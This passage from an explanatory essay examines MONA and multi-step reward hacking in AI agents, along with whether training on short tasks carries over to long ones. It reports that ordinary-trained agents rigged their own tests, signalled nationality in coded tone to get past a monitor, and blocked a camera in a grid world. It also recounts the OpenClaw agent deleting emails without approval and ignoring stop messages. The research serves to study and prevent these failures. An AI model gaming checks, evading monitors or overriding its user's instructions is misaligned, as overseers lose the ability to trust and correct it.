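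In the three-state example, suppose the agent is at the means and the overseer rates each action by the value of the state it leads to. Moving on gets 99.03 and staying gets 97.06. An agent that stays for ten steps receives 97.06 ten times, which would trap an ordinary agent at the means. But here each rating affects only the action that received it, so training favours moving on, which is rated higher every time.

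The two ratings differ by only 1.97, because a wasted step adds another −1 and loses the 0.97 that an average step earns. An overseer whose estimates were off by 3% could easily miss that difference. Christiano recommends asking overseers to compare two actions directly, for much the same reason. Estimating Alice's happiness a year from now with and without a cup of coffee is a poor way to find out whether the coffee is good for her, because the errors in the two estimates would be much larger than the coffee's effect.

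MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, the agent might write its own checklist on the third day, and the developer might score the migration against it in the third week. Ordinary training would reward the agent for writing a weak checklist, because the migration would then pass easily. Under MONA, the agent's reward for the checklist depends only on how the overseer judges it on the third day.

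This also distinguishes MONA from process supervision as developers usually apply it. If developers score each step but training still passes later rewards back, the agent is rewarded for looking good at every step and for reaching a high final score. It can do both and still cheat, as the ordinary agents did in all three of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

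The first two experiments each had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In both, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same scores and differed only in how training passed those scores back to the earlier step.

**Writing tests and then code.** The agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and wrote a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. This score counted a tenth as much as the score for the code.

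Suppose the agent can write either varied tests, 60% of which its program will pass, or trivial tests, all of which it will pass. If every test is correct, both sets earn 0.1. Ordinary training credits the varied tests with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA credits both with 0.1.

The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests, such as a set in which every correct output was the same. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the good tests. MONA didn't directly reward varied tests, since the scorer ignored variety, but only removed the incentive to abandon them. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

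The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the model could already solve such problems. To leave room for improvement, the model was told in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution.

**Deciding on loans.** The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalised any summary that referred to the applicant's nationality. The "correct" decisions matched nationality every time, but matched whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses only 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

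0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries (less than 0.002 on a scale up to 1). The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote of "very little disposable income". Changing the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

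An accident in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the agent to hide its reasons. The researchers reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still used the code. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so it found the code first.

The third experiment tested longer sequences in a small grid world. An agent has 50 steps to push boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. The developer wants only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent that pushes in one box after five steps earns 0.95. If it instead spends fifteen steps blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in, it earns 1.85.

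Ordinary training produced the second strategy. For MONA, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that pushes in a single box, and the agent learned to do the same. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the published training data of the neural-network version. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures describe trained agents and don't measure how often training produces a cheating agent. In one of the three ordinary runs by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent never learned to cheat.

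In another experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always cheated. The policy unlearned the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

In this experiment the approval was almost ideal, since it came from a policy that already solved the task. Heath replaced it with two trained classifiers, one predicting how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and the other how likely it was to belong to cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best run had no cheating, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and seldom got a box into the hole, so the result doesn't show that a more skilful agent would refrain from cheating. The second classifier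 also has to learn from examples of cheating, which an overseer who can't recognise the exploit couldn't supply.

The three experiments are good evidence that the rule removes a particular incentive, but much weaker evidence about how it would work in a project with three thousand steps. The language models took only two steps, and the longer sequences took place on a board of sixteen squares.

### Where approval may come from

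An overseer could judge an action better by waiting briefly to see its effects. Suppose the agent emails a supplier to ask for missing invoices. Ordinary training can wait to reward the email until the reply shows whether it worked, but MONA's overseer has to judge it immediately. Christiano would let the overseer carry out an action and observe its short-term consequences before judging it, since any data available to training can also help the overseer predict.

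Farquhar and colleagues advise against basing approval on observed consequences, because the consequences may be part of the exploit. In a variation on the loan experiment, they had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to it, though no one had trained it to. The agent received no reward from later steps, but the approval itself depended on the result.

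The same thing could happen on a long task if the overseer reads the complete record and only then grades each action. Say the agent's first nine actions lead the overseer to overrate the tenth. If the overseer grades all ten with that success in mind, training strengthens all ten, much as it would if the later reward had passed back. Farquhar and colleagues set out a range of options, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

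| What the approval rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task from here | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| How useful the overseer expects the action to be if the agent carries on | Misses benefits the overseer can't see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | May predict a high score without revealing the exploit behind it |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
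| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The real outcome | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used scores of that kind in their language-model experiments. It requires less of the overseer than the first, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised.

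The fourth and fifth options resemble Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight, which helps when a single reply flatters or misleads. Over many steps, though, judging an agent in hindsight gives it a reason to arrange an outcome that looks good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer that the overseer judge in advance and use other methods to counter flattery. Neither group tested an agent that gives long advice and then acts on it for weeks, which could both flatter or mislead in its advice and arrange an outcome that looks good.

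### Plans the overseer can't appreciate

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. After the game they recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues use this move, the 37th of the second game, to illustrate a drawback of MONA. An overseer would have disapproved of the move, so an agent trained on approval would probably never have learned to play it.

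In Go the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good one. The shop has no exact definition of success, so if the agent does something inexplicable and the April score goes up, the overseer may not be able to tell whether it found a better way to migrate or a gap in the check. MONA gives up the possible improvement along with the possible exploit. In early 2025 its developers didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

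The overseer's foresight is a limit, but the agent can still do better than the overseer. Suppose the approval is an accurate estimate of the reward an expert would go on to earn after each possible action. The agent then chooses

argmax over a of [ r(s, a) + expected later reward if the expert takes over ]

and Farquhar and colleagues prove that it earns at least as much as the expert from every starting point. A contractor might usually import invoices before customers out of habit, yet correctly predict, when asked, that importing customers first would leave less to repair. The agent can follow the prediction where the contractor follows the habit. If the approval instead reflects what the best possible policy would go on to earn, the agent's policy is the best possible too. Both results measure success by the reward in use, so neither offers any protection against a fault that the reward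 and the approval both ignore.

Real foresight contains errors. In the grid world, the researchers added random noise to the approval, and the agent then needed to optimise over more steps to do the task well. A version of MONA allows this by counting the next few rewards before the approval takes over:

credit_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^M·r_{t+M} + approval_{t+M+1}

Raising M generally made the agent more capable and eventually led it to block the camera. Even with considerable noise, the agent did the task without cheating over some range of M. That range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes, because the exploit then needed a longer plan. In a real task, nobody knows how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so the developer would have to guess a low value of M.

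The size of a step raises the same question. An overseer who spent one minute on each of the migration's three thousand actions would need 50 hours, while a skilled person could do the entire job in about 120. Reviewing a group of eight practice attempts this way would take 400 hours. If the overseer instead spent five minutes on every thirty actions, reviewing one attempt would take a little over eight hours. But an agent can fit a complete exploit into thirty actions, and MONA does nothing about exploits inside a single step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. Under that rule, switching off the old system would have to be a separate step.

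A model could do most of this judging and spend longer on each decision than the agent did. For example, the agent might choose a command in a second, and several models might then debate for an hour whether it was wise. Christiano hopes to train models to reason well over short stretches, which people can check, and then let them reason for longer, producing an overseer with more foresight than any one person. Whether approval can keep up with capable agents depends largely on whether this works. Limiting the agent's foresight may do little harm if the overseer has more knowledge than the agent. But if the agent has more, the developer has to choose between plans that people understand and plans that score better.

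Some good plans look bad only because the overseer lacks a fact. Suppose the agent wants to delay the customer import for two days because it has read in the new system's manual that customers imported before the tax settings can't be corrected later. An overseer who sees only the delay will mark the plan down. MONA permits the agent to explain itself before the overseer decides, but if explanations affect the reward, training also favours persuasive ones.

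### Winning approval by persuasion

According to Farquhar and colleagues, an ordinary agent can gain at each step by influencing all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the next state, its immediate reward and the approval for its current action. A MONA agent has no incentive to spend a week earning the overseer's trust so that a bad proposal will be approved on the eighth day, because that approval doesn't reward the earlier actions that built the trust. It still has an incentive to make today's proposal sound better than it is.

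MONA can't prevent tricks that an agent completes in a single step, such as the familiar one of flattering the user in a reply. In the second step of the first experiment, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Such tricks are often easier to spot than a scheme spread over many steps, but that is a practical judgement, not a proof, and it becomes less reliable as agents become more persuasive.

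An agent can learn to write persuasive plans without trying to persuade. If a model overseer happens to give higher marks to plans that mention a "rollback strategy", training will make the agent mention one more often, whether or not it can roll anything back. Reading the agent's reasoning for signs of manipulation would reveal nothing, because training can favor plans that exploit the overseer's flaw without the agent ever reasoning about it.

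Defenders of approval argue that small errors in an overseer's approval are less dangerous than small errors in a reward for outcomes. An agent that gets a point for every berry it collects has reason to seize land, money and anything else that leads to more berries. If the overseer instead approves of actions that seem a sensible way to collect berries, the overseer would disapprove of seizing land as soon as the agent proposed it. Similarly, nobody watching the boat-racing agent would have approved of another lap around the same targets.

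Critics reply that someone watching could also have corrected the boat's reward. They argue that the berry overseer has to predict which actions lead to berries, and that an overseer who predicts well enough to train a capable agent will favour acquiring land and money too. The two sides disagree about how people judge actions. If an overseer judges each action by adding up the value of its expected consequences, approval has most of the same faults as an outcome reward. But people also reject some actions without calculating anything, as most would reject killing one patient to give organs to five others. An overseer with rules like that can refuse to let the agent delete the only backup, however well the rest of the migration is expected to go.

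The rule also governs only what training rewards, and a model scored on short-term results can still have long-term aims, as in Carlsmith's gold-coin example. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge Richard Ngo's objection that a model may pursue its own aims through exploits that no reward encouraged. It could also stumble on the first half of an exploit because that half looked useful by itself. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for exploits. The grid-world agent that unlearned its cheating supports this view, at least where the overseer disapproves of the first move.

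## Whether training on short tasks carries over to long ones

Developers who don't want to wait until December, or to rely on an overseer's foresight, can train the agent on short tasks that somebody can check within minutes. When the agent gets the three-week migration, the developers either split it into parts of that size or trust that the learned behaviour will carry over to the whole job. If either approach works, feedback in instruction training stays quick however long the final task is.

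### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. Its chance of getting n steps right is

P = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who warned that a system with 95% accuracy per step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. By the same calculation, such a system has a 36% chance of finishing without an error.

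The same formula can also be used to argue for training on short tasks. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps for an agent that errs 1% of the time and 690 for one that errs 0.1% of the time. If practice on short tasks cut an agent's error rate to a tenth, the agent could do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success, without having practised on long jobs.

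Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent fixes a share c of its errors before they do any harm, the formula becomes

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

With p at 99%, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | About 1 in 12 trillion |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 99% | 74% |

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A tax status entered in the wrong field doesn't produce an error message the way a failed import does.

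Splitting the task into parts and checking each one supplies some of that outside information. Suppose the developer divides the migration's 3,000 actions into 100 parts of 30, and the agent repeats each part until it passes a check. If the agent gets each action right 99% of the time, it gets a whole part right 74% of the time, so it needs only about 135 attempts to finish all 100 parts.

This assumes that the checks never pass a faulty part. If they pass a share b of the faulty ones, the chance that a part which passed is sound is

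0.74 / (0.74 + 0.26b)

When the false-pass rate b is 1%, all 100 parts are sound 70% of the time. When b is 10%, they are all sound 3% of the time. Not every fault ruins a project. Still, a false-pass rate of 1% is a demanding standard, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed their tests.

### When sound parts don't fit together

Even a perfect check on each part can miss a fault in how two parts work together. One part of the migration imports the customers, and its test confirms that every charity has a tax status. Another part sets up invoicing, and its test issues an invoice to an invented charity whose tax status is in the field the new system reads. Both parts meet their specifications, but the import put the status in a different field, so the shop overcharges its real charities.

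A test that invoices an imported charity would catch this, but whoever divides the work has to recognize that those two parts depend on each other and need a joint test. This is difficult because 100 parts make 4,950 pairs, and the parts in most pairs are unrelated. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project well might take two months. This suggests that the division can itself be a long task, and its mistakes may not appear until someone puts the parts together.

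Agents often do poorly at this kind of work. On SlopCodeBench, they scored low partly because they broke working features while extending their own programs.

Splitting the task also doesn't reveal the slowest consequences any sooner, because none of the hundred checks includes the tax return or a call to the delivery firm.

### Learning from short chains of problems

The other hope is that an agent trained on short tasks will also be good at long ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* with school mathematics problems, which they joined into chains so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, a wallet costs ten times that, and its buyer needs $5 more. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in each letter that someone writes to two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The model earned a reward only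 if the final answer was right.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chains of increasing length, up to five problems, and tested it on unseen chains of up to eight. For comparison, they trained copies with the same amount of computing on only single problems or only chains of five.

| Further training | One problem | Chain of two | Chain of three | Chain of five | Chain of eight |
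|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Rising to chains of two | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Rising to chains of five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

The second row is bad news for training on short tasks alone. If errors were independent, raising accuracy on single problems from 82.8% to 86.8% should have raised success on chains of five from 39% to 49%. It actually rose from 3.6% to 3.9%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains need a separate skill, such as keeping track of earlier results, and add a term for it:

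s_j = p · σ_j · s_{j−1}

Here s_j is the chance that all answers through problem j are correct, p is the accuracy on a single problem, and σ_j is how reliably the model handles being that far into a chain. Training on single problems improves p but has little effect on σ_j. Part of the shortfall may have a simpler cause, since an earlier answer can put awkward numbers into an easy problem and make it harder.

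Training on short chains carried over to somewhat longer ones. Training on chains of up to two raised success on chains of three by more than eight points, and the model trained on chains of up to five solved some chains of eight, while the original model solved none. The trained model still did better when each model had 128 tries at a chain, so it had probably learned something new and not just become more consistent. But the gains shrank quickly as the chains got longer.

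Starting with short chains is also far more efficient than starting with long ones. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a chain of 100 about once in 38,000 attempts, and the rest teach it almost nothing. Suppose the developer instead trains one step at a time and moves on when the model gets that step right with probability 1 − ε. To complete the whole chain half the time, the model needs

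(1 − ε)¹⁰⁰ = 0.5

which makes ε about 0.7%, or one failure in 145 attempts. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows in proportion to the length of the chain with this method, and exponentially with direct training.

However, their proof assumes that training on shorter chains cannot teach the extra skill that a given length requires, so the last stage has to use full-length chains. A developer using this method for migrations would need far fewer three-week attempts, but would still need some. In another experiment, a training set with more short chains and fewer long ones worked about as well as an even mixture but took more computing, which is a useful trade if long attempts are scarcer than computing.

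The training also helped with some other kinds of problem. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 22.9% to 47.1% on logic puzzles, but fell slightly on geometry. Skills might transfer further in larger models than they did in this small one. All the test problems had exact answers, and the model could finish each one in a single reply.

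There is less evidence about agents that use tools. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) describes a similar method that lengthens agents' interactions in stages. The agents did well in the kinds of environment they had trained in, but the developers left adapting to new environments and unfamiliar tools for later work. *KLong* (2026) describes a more resource-intensive method that trains directly on tasks that include long-running experiments and would overflow the model's context.

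AI companies rarely publish how long their training tasks are, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from training on short tasks carrying over to longer ones. Performance on the longest tasks is also the hardest to measure. In March 2026, Cotra cited a time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because METR then had few very long tasks.

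### An agent that forgot to ask

A case from February 2026 shows how a long task can cause a problem that never appears in short trials. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used an agent called OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks. It worked well, so she gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to delete or archive but to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without asking. Goldman reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

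In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. In compaction, the software around a model condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success with it gave no evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction, and more practice of the same kind would not have helped. A developer could test for the problem in a short task by giving the agent an artificially small context, so that compaction happens within minutes, and checking whether the agent still asks before deleting. Short tasks can reproduce some long-task failures this way, but only if the developer knows which failures to look for.

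Compaction can't fully explain the failure, because the agent ignored new instructions as well as the older one it had lost. Yue sent it three messages, a minute apart, telling it to stop, and it carried on until she ran to the computer. This is one user's account of one agent, so we can't tell from it how often such failures happen, but it suggests that a requirement for approval shouldn't depend only on the agent's memory. If Yue's email account had required her to confirm every deletion, the agent could have forgotten the instruction without doing harm.

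### Progress where answers are hard to check

Yue could see at once that the agent had gone wrong, but in other work mistakes are not immediately obvious. METR's November 2026 update tested some work of this kind. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that call for judgement as well as longer tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks.

In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the evaluation designs are getting better. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Presumably, METR still wouldn't use every design that clears that bar.

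These results fit the view that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. They are better evidence about unclear feedback than about slow feedback, because an expert can probably judge a proposed evaluation in a few hours. Feedback on the choice of a research direction is both slower and less clear, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and experts may still disagree.

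The year's improvement could mean that skills from checkable work carry over to judgement, or that companies trained their models on judgement directly, for example with rubrics or expert ratings. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work, also from November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. A developer can test much inference code by running it, so a lack of clear feedback is unlikely to be the only reason agents struggle with real work.

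In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons projected from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. The exact ratios depend on converting a general capability index into hours of human work, and employees' requests differ from benchmark tasks in many ways besides how easy the results are to check. Still, gaps this large make it risky to assume that success on self-contained tasks will carry over fully to the jobs people actually assign.

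### Would long-run values be easier to train?

Limited carry-over from short tasks to long ones is a problem for training agents to follow instructions. It would be a reason to train them on people's long-run values instead only if that approach avoided the problem, and defenders of instruction training argue that it doesn't. An agent devoted to the shop owner's lifelong interests would still have to learn which tax field the new system reads, and its mistake would still go unnoticed until the accountant found it in December.

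| What the evaluator needs to know | Agent trained to follow the instruction | Agent trained on the owner's long-run values |
|---|---|---|
| Do the balances match? | Minutes | Minutes |
| Did the charities pay the right tax? | Eight months | Eight months |
| Did the migration make work for the delivery firm? | Never, unless someone asks | Never, unless someone asks |
| Was moving the records a good idea? | Not needed, because the owner has decided | Years, with no agreed standard |

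One argument for long-run values is that an agent that cared about everyone affected might look for the forgotten connection without any feedback. That would be a good reason to want such an agent, but developers would still have to determine during training whether it cared or only wrote as though it did. A narrow goal can also include consideration for others, as in Christiano's example of making an appointment without inconveniencing anyone.

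Christiano also argues that people may not need an agent to understand their values fully. Many of their goals are clear enough to teach, such as gaining resources, understanding the world better and staying in effective control of the AI systems they use. An agent could pursue these goals ingeniously without settling the harder moral questions. It could also correct errors in people's thinking while they make their own long-term plans. He expected this narrow approach to make AI much easier to control, though he said the relationship between the two was poorly understood.

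But effective control is hard to check quickly. Yue had good reason to think she controlled her agent until she tried to stop it. Christiano accepts that an agent would need a robust understanding of concepts like effective control, and an agent trained only on short, easy cases may not develop that understanding.

Training only on short tasks may also be safer. Ngo and colleagues argue that training a model directly on long, ambitious projects could give it broad goals of its own. If they are right, and skills learned on short tasks carry over poorly to long ones, developers would have a reason to use a more dangerous kind of training. A developer might then prefer an agent that needs help with long projects to one that has practised running them alone.

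### Safety research and strategy

Critics of relying on short tasks point to the work people will most need help with as AI advances. Carlsmith's concern that scores are scarce and slow to arrive applies to alignment research in particular. A method for controlling much more capable systems may seem to work until such systems exist. Strategic advice, such as whether a company should delay its next model, is even harder to score because the company can't go back and try the other choice.

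METR's first judgement task is a small sample of safety research, since safety researchers design evaluations as part of their job. None of the designs was useful, which supports the critics. But results improved within a year, so it is less safe to assume that the weakness will last.

Even a temporary weakness could matter if agents speed up AI development more than they speed up safety research. AI developers can measure many of their results quickly, for instance by running a benchmark. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

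OpenAI is more hopeful. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could also work on alignment. People at OpenAI still choose what to work on, judge which findings are worth following up, and decide whether to expand, halt or release a system.

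This division of labour is close to what Christiano had in mind, with agents doing the checkable work and people doing the long-term planning. Its benefit depends on how much of the work people have to keep. If judgement takes a share h of a project's time and agents do the rest k times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If agents do everything except judgement ten times as fast, a project that is 20% judgement goes 3.6 times as fast, and one that is 5% judgement goes 6.9 times as fast. The first project can never go more than five times as fast, however fast the agents become. If safety research needs more judgement than the development of new models, the same agents will widen the gap between them.

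Some safety research can be checked quickly. For example, a developer can plant a known fault in a program, see within minutes whether a monitoring system finds it, and repeat the test thousands of times. Agents trained on short tasks could be very useful for this kind of work. But developers can't safely test whether a model will still behave well once people can no longer correct it, because they couldn't recover from a bad result.

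People don't get much practice at such questions either. The crew in Byrnes's moon-landing example succeeded by combining skills learned on smaller tasks, and agents may do the same. But the crew and its engineers could tell within days whether the mission had worked, while a research team that accepts a persuasive but mistaken safety argument might not find out for years.
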